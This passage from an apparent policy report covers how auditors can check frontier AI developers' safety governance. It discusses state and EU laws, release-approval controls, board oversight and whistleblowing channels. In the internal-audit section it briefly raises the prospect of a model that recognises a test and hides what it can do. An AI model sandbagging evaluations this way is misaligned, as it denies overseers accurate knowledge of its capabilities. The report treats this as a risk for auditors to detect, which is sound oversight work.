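An auditor could still examine the whistleblowing channel indirectly. Section 10 requires the company to comply with its framework, so if the framework promises that staff can report breaches anonymously, the audit covers that promise. AIWI notes that Anthropic has published a policy on reporting non-compliance with its safety framework. If a company keeps its whistleblowing policy separate from its framework, the audit would not cover the channel.

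Under Section 10, the auditor has two main tasks. The first is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain each material deviation. This is a test of operating effectiveness. The law defines neither substantial compliance nor material deviation, so she has to decide whether, say, one late sign-off in five releases is material. Her second task is to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for carrying out the framework.

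That is the closest any of the three state laws comes to addressing who can stop a release. It covers both the design of the controls and the standing of the people who run them. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a head of safety who learns about releases only when they are announced is not "empowered". But the company still decides in its framework which powers the job should have, and the law does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework's risk thresholds or safeguards are good enough. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the audit tests compliance but not adequacy.

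The law also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and take no notes.

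Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a summary. It can redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also send the state a redacted copy. The company keeps the unredacted version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report may not appear until late 2028 or later. The duty to follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts soon afterwards will have only a few months of conduct to examine. A developer that already publishes a framework under SB 53 could voluntarily give the auditor a longer record. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

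The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit carried out and failing to comply with the framework.

The whistleblowing section of Illinois's law is nearly identical to the one in California's SB 53. Both require an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these as going beyond California. Illinois's version is arguably weaker, because its list of violations that carry a penalty does not mention the channel and the Act gives nobody a private right to sue over it. In California, a court can award legal fees to someone who wins a case under the whistleblowing section. Retaliation is better covered, because Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any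 employee who reports a violation of the new law in good faith.

### California's verifiers and its register of auditors

Illinois has created demand for auditors but no body to license them. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors, but California has created little demand for auditors.

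SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's Government Operations Agency, which will set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. CIO Dive reports that the organisations will be able to assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law. A developer could perhaps ask one to check its compliance with SB 53, but it has no duty to do so.

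AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Its relevance to governance auditors depends on its definitions. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a 2025 draft defined an AI auditor as someone who assesses "an AI system or model" for a third party, and a covered audit as one that a state statute requires. Legislators may have changed this wording before the bill passed. If they kept it, the register might not cover firms that examine board minutes and whistleblowing files, or audits that companies commission voluntarily.

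Together, the two laws could create a pool of recognised auditors, which Illinois developers will need by 2028, though neither law requires anyone to hire them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how companies can meet those duties. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, such as an analysis of the gaps between its own measures and the Code's.

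Commitment 8 of the chapter deals with responsibility inside the company. It is more exact about who does what than any of the American laws. A signatory divides the work into four roles:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company handles systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** members of the management team are responsible for managing the risks, and they can pass particular risks to the managers of operational teams.
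- **Support and monitoring:** at least one senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, helps and watches the risk owners. This person cannot also run research, product development or another core activity that may create the risk.
- **Assurance:** a chief audit executive or someone similar, with an internal audit function or its equivalent, tells the board or another independent body whether the company's risk processes are adequate.

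These roles correspond closely to the Three Lines Model, including the separate second line that the White House Accord lacks. An auditor can check each role with a factual question, such as whether the person who monitors risk also has release targets to meet. Under the Code, a signatory that assigns all four roles in this way, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the measure on responsibilities. Other signatories can try to show that a different arrangement works as well.

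The commitment also requires signatories to give these people appropriate resources and to promote a healthy risk culture. Kodama and Chen summarise the culture measure as allowing staff to challenge risk decisions, maintaining channels for concerns, and giving risk staff enough independence and the right incentives to estimate risk correctly. Signatories should tell workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year and not retaliate in any way. The Code's signs of a healthy culture also include anonymous staff surveys and evidence that people use the reporting channels and that the company acts on the reports. These signs are closer to measures of outcome effectiveness than anything in SB 53.

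The Code calls for external assurance on governance only where "appropriate". It is firmer about external testing of models. A signatory should have independent external evaluators test each new model unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The company itself must assess, at least once a year, whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. It sends its framework and model reports to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and publishes summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risk.

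Signatories to the Code have been expected to comply since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce the Act's underlying duties from August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, 3% of turnover is far more than any of the American penalties. The fine is for breaching the Act, so a company that departs from the Code can still argue that it met its duties in another way.

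### The Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office's tool

The Code is voluntary, but the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is binding and applies across industries. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and name an impartial person or department to follow up on it. Within three months of the acknowledgement, the company must tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why.

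California's SB 53 requires monthly updates to the reporter but sets no deadline for acknowledging a report. The Directive requires an acknowledgement within a week, but the reporter may then hear nothing of substance for almost three months. A company with staff in both places could meet both timetables by acknowledging each report within a week and sending monthly updates.

The AI Act extended the Directive to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. Before then, a researcher who reported that her employer had skipped a risk assessment under the AI Act could be sure of protection only if the employer had also broken a rule on the Directive's older list, such as one on product safety or data protection. According to Kodama and Chen, the new protection covers employees with contracts under EU law, so a developer's staff in Dublin or Paris may have rights that colleagues on the same project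 in San Francisco lack.

The Directive binds companies through national laws, which vary. Each country decides, for example, whether companies must accept anonymous reports and what the penalties are for retaliation or for obstructing a report. The Directive does not require an outside audit of the reporting channel.

Staff can also report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the regulator, the AI Office, through an online tool it opened in November 2025, and they can do so anonymously. This tool and the California attorney general's hotline limit what an auditor can learn inside a company, because an employee who trusts neither her managers nor the internal channel may report outside the company, and the company's files will contain no record of it.

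### The White House Accord and its follow-up

None of the American or European rules had led to an outside governance audit when the six company leaders signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The accord's four layers involve more checking than SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires, but no agency can fine a company that signs and then does nothing.

If the signatories keep to the White House's timetable, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The first outside audits of governance at American frontier developers may therefore take place under the Accord, which lets each company negotiate the scope of its audit and sends the report to the company's own directors. The Illinois law, by contrast, specifies what the report must contain and requires the company to publish it.

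California's SB 53 gives the Accord a little indirect legal force because it forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a signatory announced that an auditor had found its controls working when the auditor had found the opposite, the state's attorney general could probably act, although nobody has tested this.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

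The federal government opposes the state laws. According to IAPP, a December 2025 executive order sought to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Such an order does not override a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois passed SB 315 despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the Trump administration, and California followed with its two September laws.

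Airia, a software vendor, describes a proposed federal "Great American AI Act" under which independent verification organisations would audit large developers twice a year, covering transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Requiring audits of whistleblower protections would go further than Illinois does. However, a vendor's summary is weak evidence of a bill's terms, and Airia itself says the audit specifications were largely undefined. Another bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had not passed when AIWI reviewed the gaps in existing law in January 2026.

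The three state laws provide for federal action in different ways. California and New York can let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but the developer's other duties under state law remain. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only one that requires equivalent independent audits. The Accord would not qualify on its present terms because it is voluntary. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. An auditor working on models for the armed forces would have to check those contracts before using SB 53 as a criterion.

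| Rule | Who is covered | Procedures required | Outside audit of governance | Disclosure | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Framework, anonymous channel, notice to staff | None | Framework, changes to it, report with each model | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Framework | None | As in California, plus a state list of developers | $1m, then $3m | 1 January 2027 |
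| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Framework, anonymous channel, notice to staff | Annual, on the framework and related disclosures | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | $1m, then $3m | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification bodies and AI auditors | Standards of expertise and independence | Voluntary | Register of auditors | None for developers that don't take part | SB 813: 1 January 2027 |
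| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations | Four risk roles, reporting channels, healthy risk culture | Where "appropriate" | Documents to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15m, under the AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Companies with 50 or more workers | Channel with seven-day acknowledgement and three-month feedback | None | Feedback to the reporter | Set by each country | August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
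| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, internal checking team, board committee | Yes, but voluntary | Reports to the board committee | None | Auditors due by the end of December 2026 |

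## Checking who decides about safety and whether the rules were followed

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to report whether a frontier developer "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, and the law leaves most of the method to them. The company writes the framework, some of it in very open-ended language, and its staff record the year's decisions for their own purposes. An auditor has to settle what each promise means in practice before she can look for evidence that the company kept it.

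### From a promise to a test

Some commitments are worded so loosely that a company cannot break them. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 policy in which Anthropic "may" ask outside experts for input before its final decisions, and a Google DeepMind framework under which the company expects its security measures to "evolve substantially". They suggest that companies replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which require a company to act when a stated event occurs. For example, if a developer commits to consulting outside experts whenever a model passes a named test of weapons knowledge, an auditor can list the models that passed and ask whom the company consulted.

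The paper describes three ways to assess compliance with frameworks as companies write them now. The easiest is for the auditor to grade each commitment as written, either pass or fail or on a scale from compliant to noncompliant. Outsiders can compare her grades with the published wording, and nobody has to prepare anything in advance. But she has to interpret the commitments as she grades them. Suppose a company has promised to seek internal and external feedback on its report about a model's capabilities, and staff emailed the report to one friendly professor on the evening before launch. One auditor could pass this and another could fail it, and both could defend their grades. The grade also gives the company little idea of what to fix.

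Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can turn the framework into controls before the auditor arrives. They write down an objective and then the specific steps that should achieve it. In the paper's example, the objective is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use) stays accurate after release. Five controls support it:

- Two named members of staff monitor the safety case.
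- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model every quarter.
- The team meets to check the safety case after each release.

The auditor tests a random selection of these. Two auditors would probably agree on whether the quarterly review took place, and if it didn't, the company knows what to fix. But a good set of controls is expensive to write, may need rewriting before the next review, and can make a company slow to respond to a new danger. The company also helps choose the controls, so it could choose easy ones. All five controls could be in place while the safety case went out of date, for instance because the two monitors had no time to read new test results. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the controls would achieve the objective before she checks whether staff followed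 them.

The most elaborate method rates processes for maturity, usually on five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply it to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. A company at level one makes few forecasts or none. At level two it forecasts on a regular cycle, and at level three it does so consistently and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. Level five requires forecasters with an outstanding measured record, which the reviewer can recalculate. The company complies if it reaches the target it set beforehand, often level three. The method suits work, such as forecasting, that people can do on schedule but badly. However, it takes substantial resources to set up, and it can draw attention to gradual improvement when the company needs one urgent fix. Companies rarely use maturity ratings to test compliance. Homewood and colleagues conclude that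 the ratings probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, because compliance depends only on whether the company reaches the target level.

Controls work best for release decisions, because an approval has a date and a person who gave it. The auditor should still print each original commitment beside the control that replaced it, so that readers can see whether the control demands less than the commitment did.

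### Four kinds of evidence

The method can only be as reliable as the records it uses. Homewood and colleagues sort these records into four kinds. To see how they differ, suppose a company requires its safety committee to discuss every model before release.

Structural evidence covers how the company intends to govern itself. An auditor would learn from the committee's charter and the organisation chart that the committee exists, who sits on it and who it reports to. A few senior people can supply these documents quickly and with little security risk, but the documents don't show whether the committee ever meets.

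Procedural evidence is the records produced by carrying out the process, such as agendas, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. The auditor could use these to establish that the committee met about a particular model on a particular day. The files may contain personal data and trade secrets, and staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may move awkward conversations to channels that keep no record.

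To gather operational evidence, the auditor might sit in on a meeting, interview the people who prepare the papers, or follow one decision from start to finish. This is how she would learn, for example, that the committee usually receives the test results an hour before it meets. These methods take up a lot of staff time and expose more of the company's workings to an outsider.

Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems that run them. An auditor might learn from server logs, for example, that customers were already using the model when the committee met to discuss it. This evidence is the hardest to dispute, but it is also the most sensitive and needs specialists to interpret.

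Documents and interviews cost little, but an auditor of governance who relies on them alone can miss failures to follow the rules. Gomez and colleagues cite the American credit-reporting company Equifax as an example. Investigators of its 2017 data breach found that it had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but staff had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

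The evidence a company provides also limits how an auditor can assess it. Homewood and colleagues point out that a company which hands over only structural documents can't sensibly ask for a test of its controls, because such tests usually need more detailed evidence. The auditor should then narrow her conclusion. Gomez and colleagues describe two assurance levels from the auditing profession: reasonable assurance, which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, and limited assurance, which auditors give when they have done less work or seen less evidence. An opinion based only on a charter and an organisation chart could give at most limited assurance about the design of the company's governance.

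### Testing one release rule from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes two commitments that govern releases. A designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is responsible for "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". The company will also publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

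The rule doesn't define what counts as passing, and Anthropic explains in the same document that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In practice, a model passes when the RSO approves it. An auditor can check whether the RSO gave that approval, whether it came in time and what information the RSO had, but she can't use the rule to check whether the RSO was right.

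The word "relevant" doesn't specify which releases need approval, and "significantly more capable" leaves the comparison to the company's judgement. The wording also doesn't require approval before launch, though approval afterwards would be pointless. The auditor should write down her interpretation and agree on it with the company before either looks at the records, so that neither can adjust it to suit the result. A reasonable interpretation gives five controls.

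| Control | Records to request | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before each public release, a named person records whether the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, with reasons | The dated decision and the test scores behind it | No record, no reasons, or a decision made after launch |
| If it is, staff complete a written analysis of the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from models that sabotage high-stakes work, and from automated AI research | Every draft, the final analysis and reviewers' comments | A risk left out, or a serious comment that nobody answered |
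| The RSO approves in writing after receiving the analysis and before launch | The approval, the message that delivered the analysis, and the launch log | No approval, a late one, or one given before the analysis arrived |
| Engineers launch the version that evaluators tested, with the safeguards that the analysis describes | Digital fingerprints of both versions, and the list of active safeguards | A different version, or a missing safeguard, without a fresh assessment |
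| The company publishes the analysis by launch day | The web page and its history | Late or missing publication |

Anthropic's wording does not include the fourth control, which checks that customers received the same model that evaluators tested. An assessment of a different model would be of little use. Gomez and colleagues recommend comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the tested and released models. The fingerprints will differ if someone retrained the model after the tests.

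Next the auditor needs a complete list of releases. She should build it from public release notes and the logs of the systems that serve customers, because a list from the safety team would omit any model that bypassed it. Major models come out only a few times a year, so she can test them all. She should sample the smaller updates that the company exempted from the analysis because it judged them not to be significantly more capable.

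Suppose there were forty such updates in the year and four had a missing or late record. If she picks ten at random, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. With twenty, the chance rises to about 95%. She should also choose some deliberately, such as updates released the same week as a rival's launch, and spread her sample across the year. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which staff follow procedures more carefully when they know a review is coming.

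The records won't explain everything, so she interviews people separately and compares their answers with the files:

- **An evaluator:** When did you finish the last test, and did anyone change the model afterwards? Did anyone ask you to reword a finding?
- **The RSO:** Which release did you last delay, and what happened next? What result would have made you refuse this one?
- **A product manager:** When did you promise customers a launch date, and had the RSO approved the model by then?
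- **A release engineer:** What would happen if you tried to launch a model without approval? Could you show me on a test system?

The last question can let an auditor test the approval process during an interview. If a demonstration launch goes through without approval, the process depends on everyone remembering to ask for it.

A launch over the RSO's written refusal would be about as serious as a breach of this rule can be. It is less serious if everyone remembers an approval but nobody can produce a record of it, because the control failed but the decision itself may have been sound. Where the wording is too vague for a finding, Homewood and colleagues allow the reviewer to report that she can't determine compliance, which is more useful than passing the developer anyway.

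The company then has to decide how to respond to a failure. It can carry on as before, or hold back certain releases until it has fixed the most important areas or until it complies everywhere. Stricter responses give staff more reason to comply, but they burden the company more and tempt managers to accept a hasty fix so that launches can resume. The paper suggests choosing the important areas and the consequences before the review starts, when nobody yet knows which launch could be delayed.

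### Who can stop a release

An auditor who finds the RSO's signature on a decision can also ask who could overrule her and who would find out. For each board or committee involved in the decision, the auditor can examine its members, the information they receive, its minutes, its power to stop a release, and the occasions when management went against its advice.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in how large developers' frameworks assign and check authority over safety decisions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The report recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the staff on its Safety Advisory Group. It found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it called for clear decision-making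 authority, an executive risk officer and independent audit. The panel worked from public documents and a company survey, so the answer may be clear inside Google DeepMind. An auditor could settle much of the question by asking for the document that delegates authority over releases and checking who can refuse one.

The criticism of OpenAI is harder to settle because there is a reasonable case for letting leaders overrule advisers. Somebody has to answer for the decision, and a committee that nobody can overrule becomes the decision-maker, possibly without the seniority or information to do the job. But the executives who can overrule advisers also gain from the launch, so much depends on whether someone with less at stake learns of an override in time to reverse it. Under OpenAI's original 2023 framework, according to Schuett, the board had to take part in certain decisions and could overrule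 senior management. An auditor would therefore want to see every recommendation the advisers made, the decision that followed, the reason for any difference, and the date directors heard about it.

A year in which leaders never overrode their advisers is as ambiguous as a year of unbroken approvals, because the advisers may have learned to recommend only what the leaders would accept. Auditors can look for signs of this by comparing drafts of recommendations with the final versions. If the first version was "delay" and the final version was "proceed with monitoring", the auditor should ask the people who wrote both why the recommendation changed.

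The auditor lists who sits on each body that decides about safety, who appointed them, who can remove them, and whether their pay depends on a model's launch. She also checks whether any member understands the evidence, since a board of financiers may be independent but unable to question a biological weapons evaluation.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO make the final decision on each Risk Report, a document published every three to six months that covers the dangers of the company's models and whether the benefits justify them. They then promptly send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic doesn't define "promptly" in days, and directors can't influence a release if they learn of the decision afterwards. The auditor should therefore compare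 the date on which directors received the papers with the dates of any releases that relied on them. She should also compare the board's papers with the evaluators' original reports and look for warnings that were weakened or left out.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the dangers other developers' models already create. Executives can avoid these votes by treating the argument as minor. An auditor should check each report for comparisons with competitors and, if she finds any but no vote was held, ask who decided they were too minor to require one.

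Anthropic has also given the RSO jobs that can conflict. The same person approves releases, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations. An RSO who approved a doubtful release could then rule that the policy permitted it. As a partial safeguard, staff can take a report to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, and complaints about the RSO's own conduct also go to a member of the board. However, the procedure for Risk Reports has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO, so an auditor should ask what happened the last time they disagreed.

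Gomez and colleagues suggest that the auditor check the minutes for a case in which the framework stopped or materially changed a decision, and for any deployment that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved concern. Both checks require unredacted minutes. Even then, a company secretary may record an hour of argument only as "the board discussed the report", so the auditor should also interview directors separately and ask what they remember disputing.

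A committee with written authority to halt a release may still find that authority hard to use. The auditor should find out whether the committee can meet without the chief executive, whether it can hire its own experts, and whom it would call to have a model withdrawn. She could also ask for a rehearsal of a withdrawal. If the engineers on duty have never heard of the committee, or would check with their manager before acting on its request, the committee has little power in practice.

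### What Anthropic promised and what it has published

Anthropic has made unusually specific promises about checking whether it follows its own policy. Under version 3.4, it will commission an outside review about once a year of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review leaves out "substantive outcomes", which makes it a compliance review in Homewood and colleagues' terms. The company also regularly reviews its own implementation and lets staff report possible breaches, anonymously if they wish. It promises to investigate each report promptly, document it and update the board every quarter, whether or not it substantiated anything. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

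In a separate process, outside experts review the reasoning in a Risk Report to check whether Anthropic's judgements about risk are sound, and they publish their disagreements. Anthropic must arrange this review only when the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits something important. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

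Less has been published about results. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the 26 May edition contains no findings from an outside procedural review. A year earlier, Homewood and colleagues had recorded the company's commitment to commission one. The commitment doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish the findings, so a reader can't tell from the log whether a review took place. An auditor could ask for the reviewer's contract and report.

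The log does contain Anthropic's review of its own first year under the policy, published in October 2024. The company listed four shortfalls:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts.
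- Evaluations in one area did not establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such a list, and an auditor would value it, but Anthropic chose what to include and judged how serious the items were. It also responded to the late evaluations by doubling the interval between evaluations to six months. Its reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible, but an auditor should still record that the company extended the deadline after missing it.

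Anthropic's change to its autonomy tests is a documented case where it is disputable whether a developer broke its framework. Anthropic acknowledged that its old policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a policy update when it changed the tasks. The company would have broken its rule under that reading, but it preferred a reading under which it had only replaced placeholders with better tests. It argued that the new tasks gave stronger evidence about whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

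To settle whether the company complied, an auditor would have needed the exact policy text in force on the day, along with drafts or emails from when staff wrote the clause. Better tests would not have settled it. She would also have looked for the person who decided that no update was necessary, and for a note of the reasons written at the time. She would have checked when staff replaced the tasks, because a change made before they saw any results looks like routine improvement, while one made after a model had done worryingly well looks suspicious. Results from both sets of tasks on the same model would have shown her whether the switch affected the conclusion. Finally, she would have checked whether the board knew about the switch, since the board had to approve policy updates but had none to review in this case.

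A larger argument began in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels, and to pause if it did not.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safety standards are now industry recommendations, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for safety, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the wider retreat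 from pause commitments by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost", and the report recommended that Anthropic reverse its part in it.

A company that weakens a promise by the proper procedure has not broken it, but an auditor needs to examine the period just before the change. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. The dates alone are not evidence that the company changed the rules to escape them, and a rewrite of that size must have taken much longer than two weeks. To rule out that motive, an auditor would need the evaluators' individual opinions, the assessments of models the company was using only internally, and the drafts that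 went to the board. If the people responsible had concluded before 24 February that a model had crossed the threshold, the old promise applied to that model until that day.

The rewrite also changed what later auditors can test. Under the old policy, an auditor could ask whether the required safeguards were in place when a model crossed a threshold, but now she will more often ask whether a report came out on time and whether the right people approved it. Anthropic must either maintain the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes to them, so it can sometimes drop a safeguard and remain compliant if it discloses the change. Its safety roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, and an auditor can check whether it grades itself honestly. She should also confirm that she has the right document, because Anthropic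 handles legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks.

### The case for internal auditors

Much of Schuett's case for an internal audit function concerns the tests that companies rely on when deciding whether to release a model. He gives four reasons why these tests might mislead a company. The company may not test for a particular danger. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. And most tests measure only behaviour, so a model that could recognise a test might hide what it can do.

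Internal auditors could examine how the company decides which tests to run, try to predict later results from earlier ones, attend the meetings where staff interpret the scores, and, with enough skill, test whether a model behaves deceptively. They could also check compliance with the safety framework throughout the year. Schuett worries that staff might otherwise comply only on the surface.

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but none of them concerns an AI developer. The association is also weak evidence that auditors cause the improvement, because well-run companies may be more likely to hire them. Schuett also co-wrote Homewood and colleagues' paper on outside reviews, so the two proposals are less independent than they look.

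The most obvious drawback of internal audits is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might well have found flaws in the risk assessment and added weeks or months. He thinks this would have benefited society and possibly OpenAI, though people waiting to launch a product may disagree. He argues that a rushed release can also be expensive, recalling that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

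Recruitment is also difficult because few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the audit function. Employees know the company and can see sensitive material safely, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. A contractor can start quickly and looks more independent, but has to take secrets outside the company and may also sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. The British bank Monzo moved in stages from a fully contracted audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024, so a developer can change its approach later.

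Their sample audit plan sets aside 100 days for cyber capability evaluations, 100 for the filters that block dangerous outputs and 80 for incident response. These 280 days of work do not cover how the company decides on releases. For urgent problems, such as a deployment without the required sign-off, they suggest a rapid review that gives limited assurance and takes six to eight weeks, which is still slow compared with the pace of releases.

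All of this could be worthless if management captures the auditors. An internal auditor formally reports to the board, but she has lunch with the executives, needs their staff to answer her emails, and may hope for a job in one of their departments. Schuett therefore wants external auditors as well. Gomez and colleagues also warn that a developer short of specialists may borrow engineers to audit controls they helped design. They recommend a cooling-off period before anyone reviews their own former work.

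An external auditor can look for signs of capture in the internal audit team by asking who hired its head, who sets that person's pay, and who could dismiss them. The auditor can also compare draft reports with final ones, find out who asked for each softened finding, and check which subjects the audit plan has avoided. If the internal team has spent two years on expense claims and password rules and has never reviewed a model release, the board should know who decided that.

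## Checking a whistleblowing channel from first report to closed case

Release records and board minutes mostly cover concerns that reached someone in charge. An auditor examines the whistleblowing channel to find out what happened to the others. She asks for a list of every report the company received during the year, picks some, and follows each from the day a staff member raised it to the day somebody closed it.

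Her first criterion is the company's own whistleblowing policy, which few companies have made public. OpenAI published a 3-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic has published a policy that covers breaches of its safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no full public policy by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. All three have, however, answered the institute's survey questions about their internal policies.

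The Institute scores these policies on 29 items, which an auditor can use to fill gaps in a company's own text. It took most of the items from ISO 37002, the EU's Whistleblower Directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some about AI. An audit plan based on these items might look like this.

| Stage | Criterion | Auditor's test | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
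| Scope | Anyone who might notice a danger can report it, even if it breaks no rule | Read the reports that the company turned away | The channel rejects a former employee, or a concern that is not a violation |
| Intake | Staff have several routes, including an anonymous one that allows replies | Compare the hotline's log with the company's list of cases | A warning to a manager never becomes a case |
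| Triage | A handler with no stake in the matter sorts reports by written rules and notes the reason | Sort a sample again without seeing the first decision | The handler files a safety warning as a difference of opinion |
| Choice of investigator | The investigator is independent of the team concerned and can judge the evidence | Check the investigator's manager, past projects and bonus | The only available expert works for that team |
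| Investigation | The investigator can get data and interviews without a manager's consent | Trace each conclusion to evidence in the file | The file holds the team's explanation and little else |
| Feedback | The reporter hears the result and the reasons by a deadline | Compare the dates and read the messages | She learns only that the review is over |
| Appeal | Someone new can reopen the case | Ask who decided the last appeal | No route exists, or the same people decide again |
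| Escalation | Serious cases reach directors, including complaints about executives | Compare the directors' papers with the case files | A summary leaves out the worst case |
| Closure and records | The company makes the promised fix before it closes the case, and keeps the file | Look for the fix, then request an old file | The case closes on a promise |

### Who may report, and about what

A researcher might think her colleagues stopped testing a new model's hacking skills too early, even though they ran every test the company's framework requires and the model stayed below the danger threshold. She believes a few more days of work would have pushed it over. Nobody has broken a law or a company rule, so a channel that accepts only reports of violations would not accept hers.

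xAI's channel may be of that kind. In the November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI said that its policy covered violations of laws and regulations. It did not select the options for breaches of its safety framework or for safety concerns that break no policy, both of which Google DeepMind selected. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broad on this point. It accepts any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society, and its examples include gaps in testing and weak safeguards.

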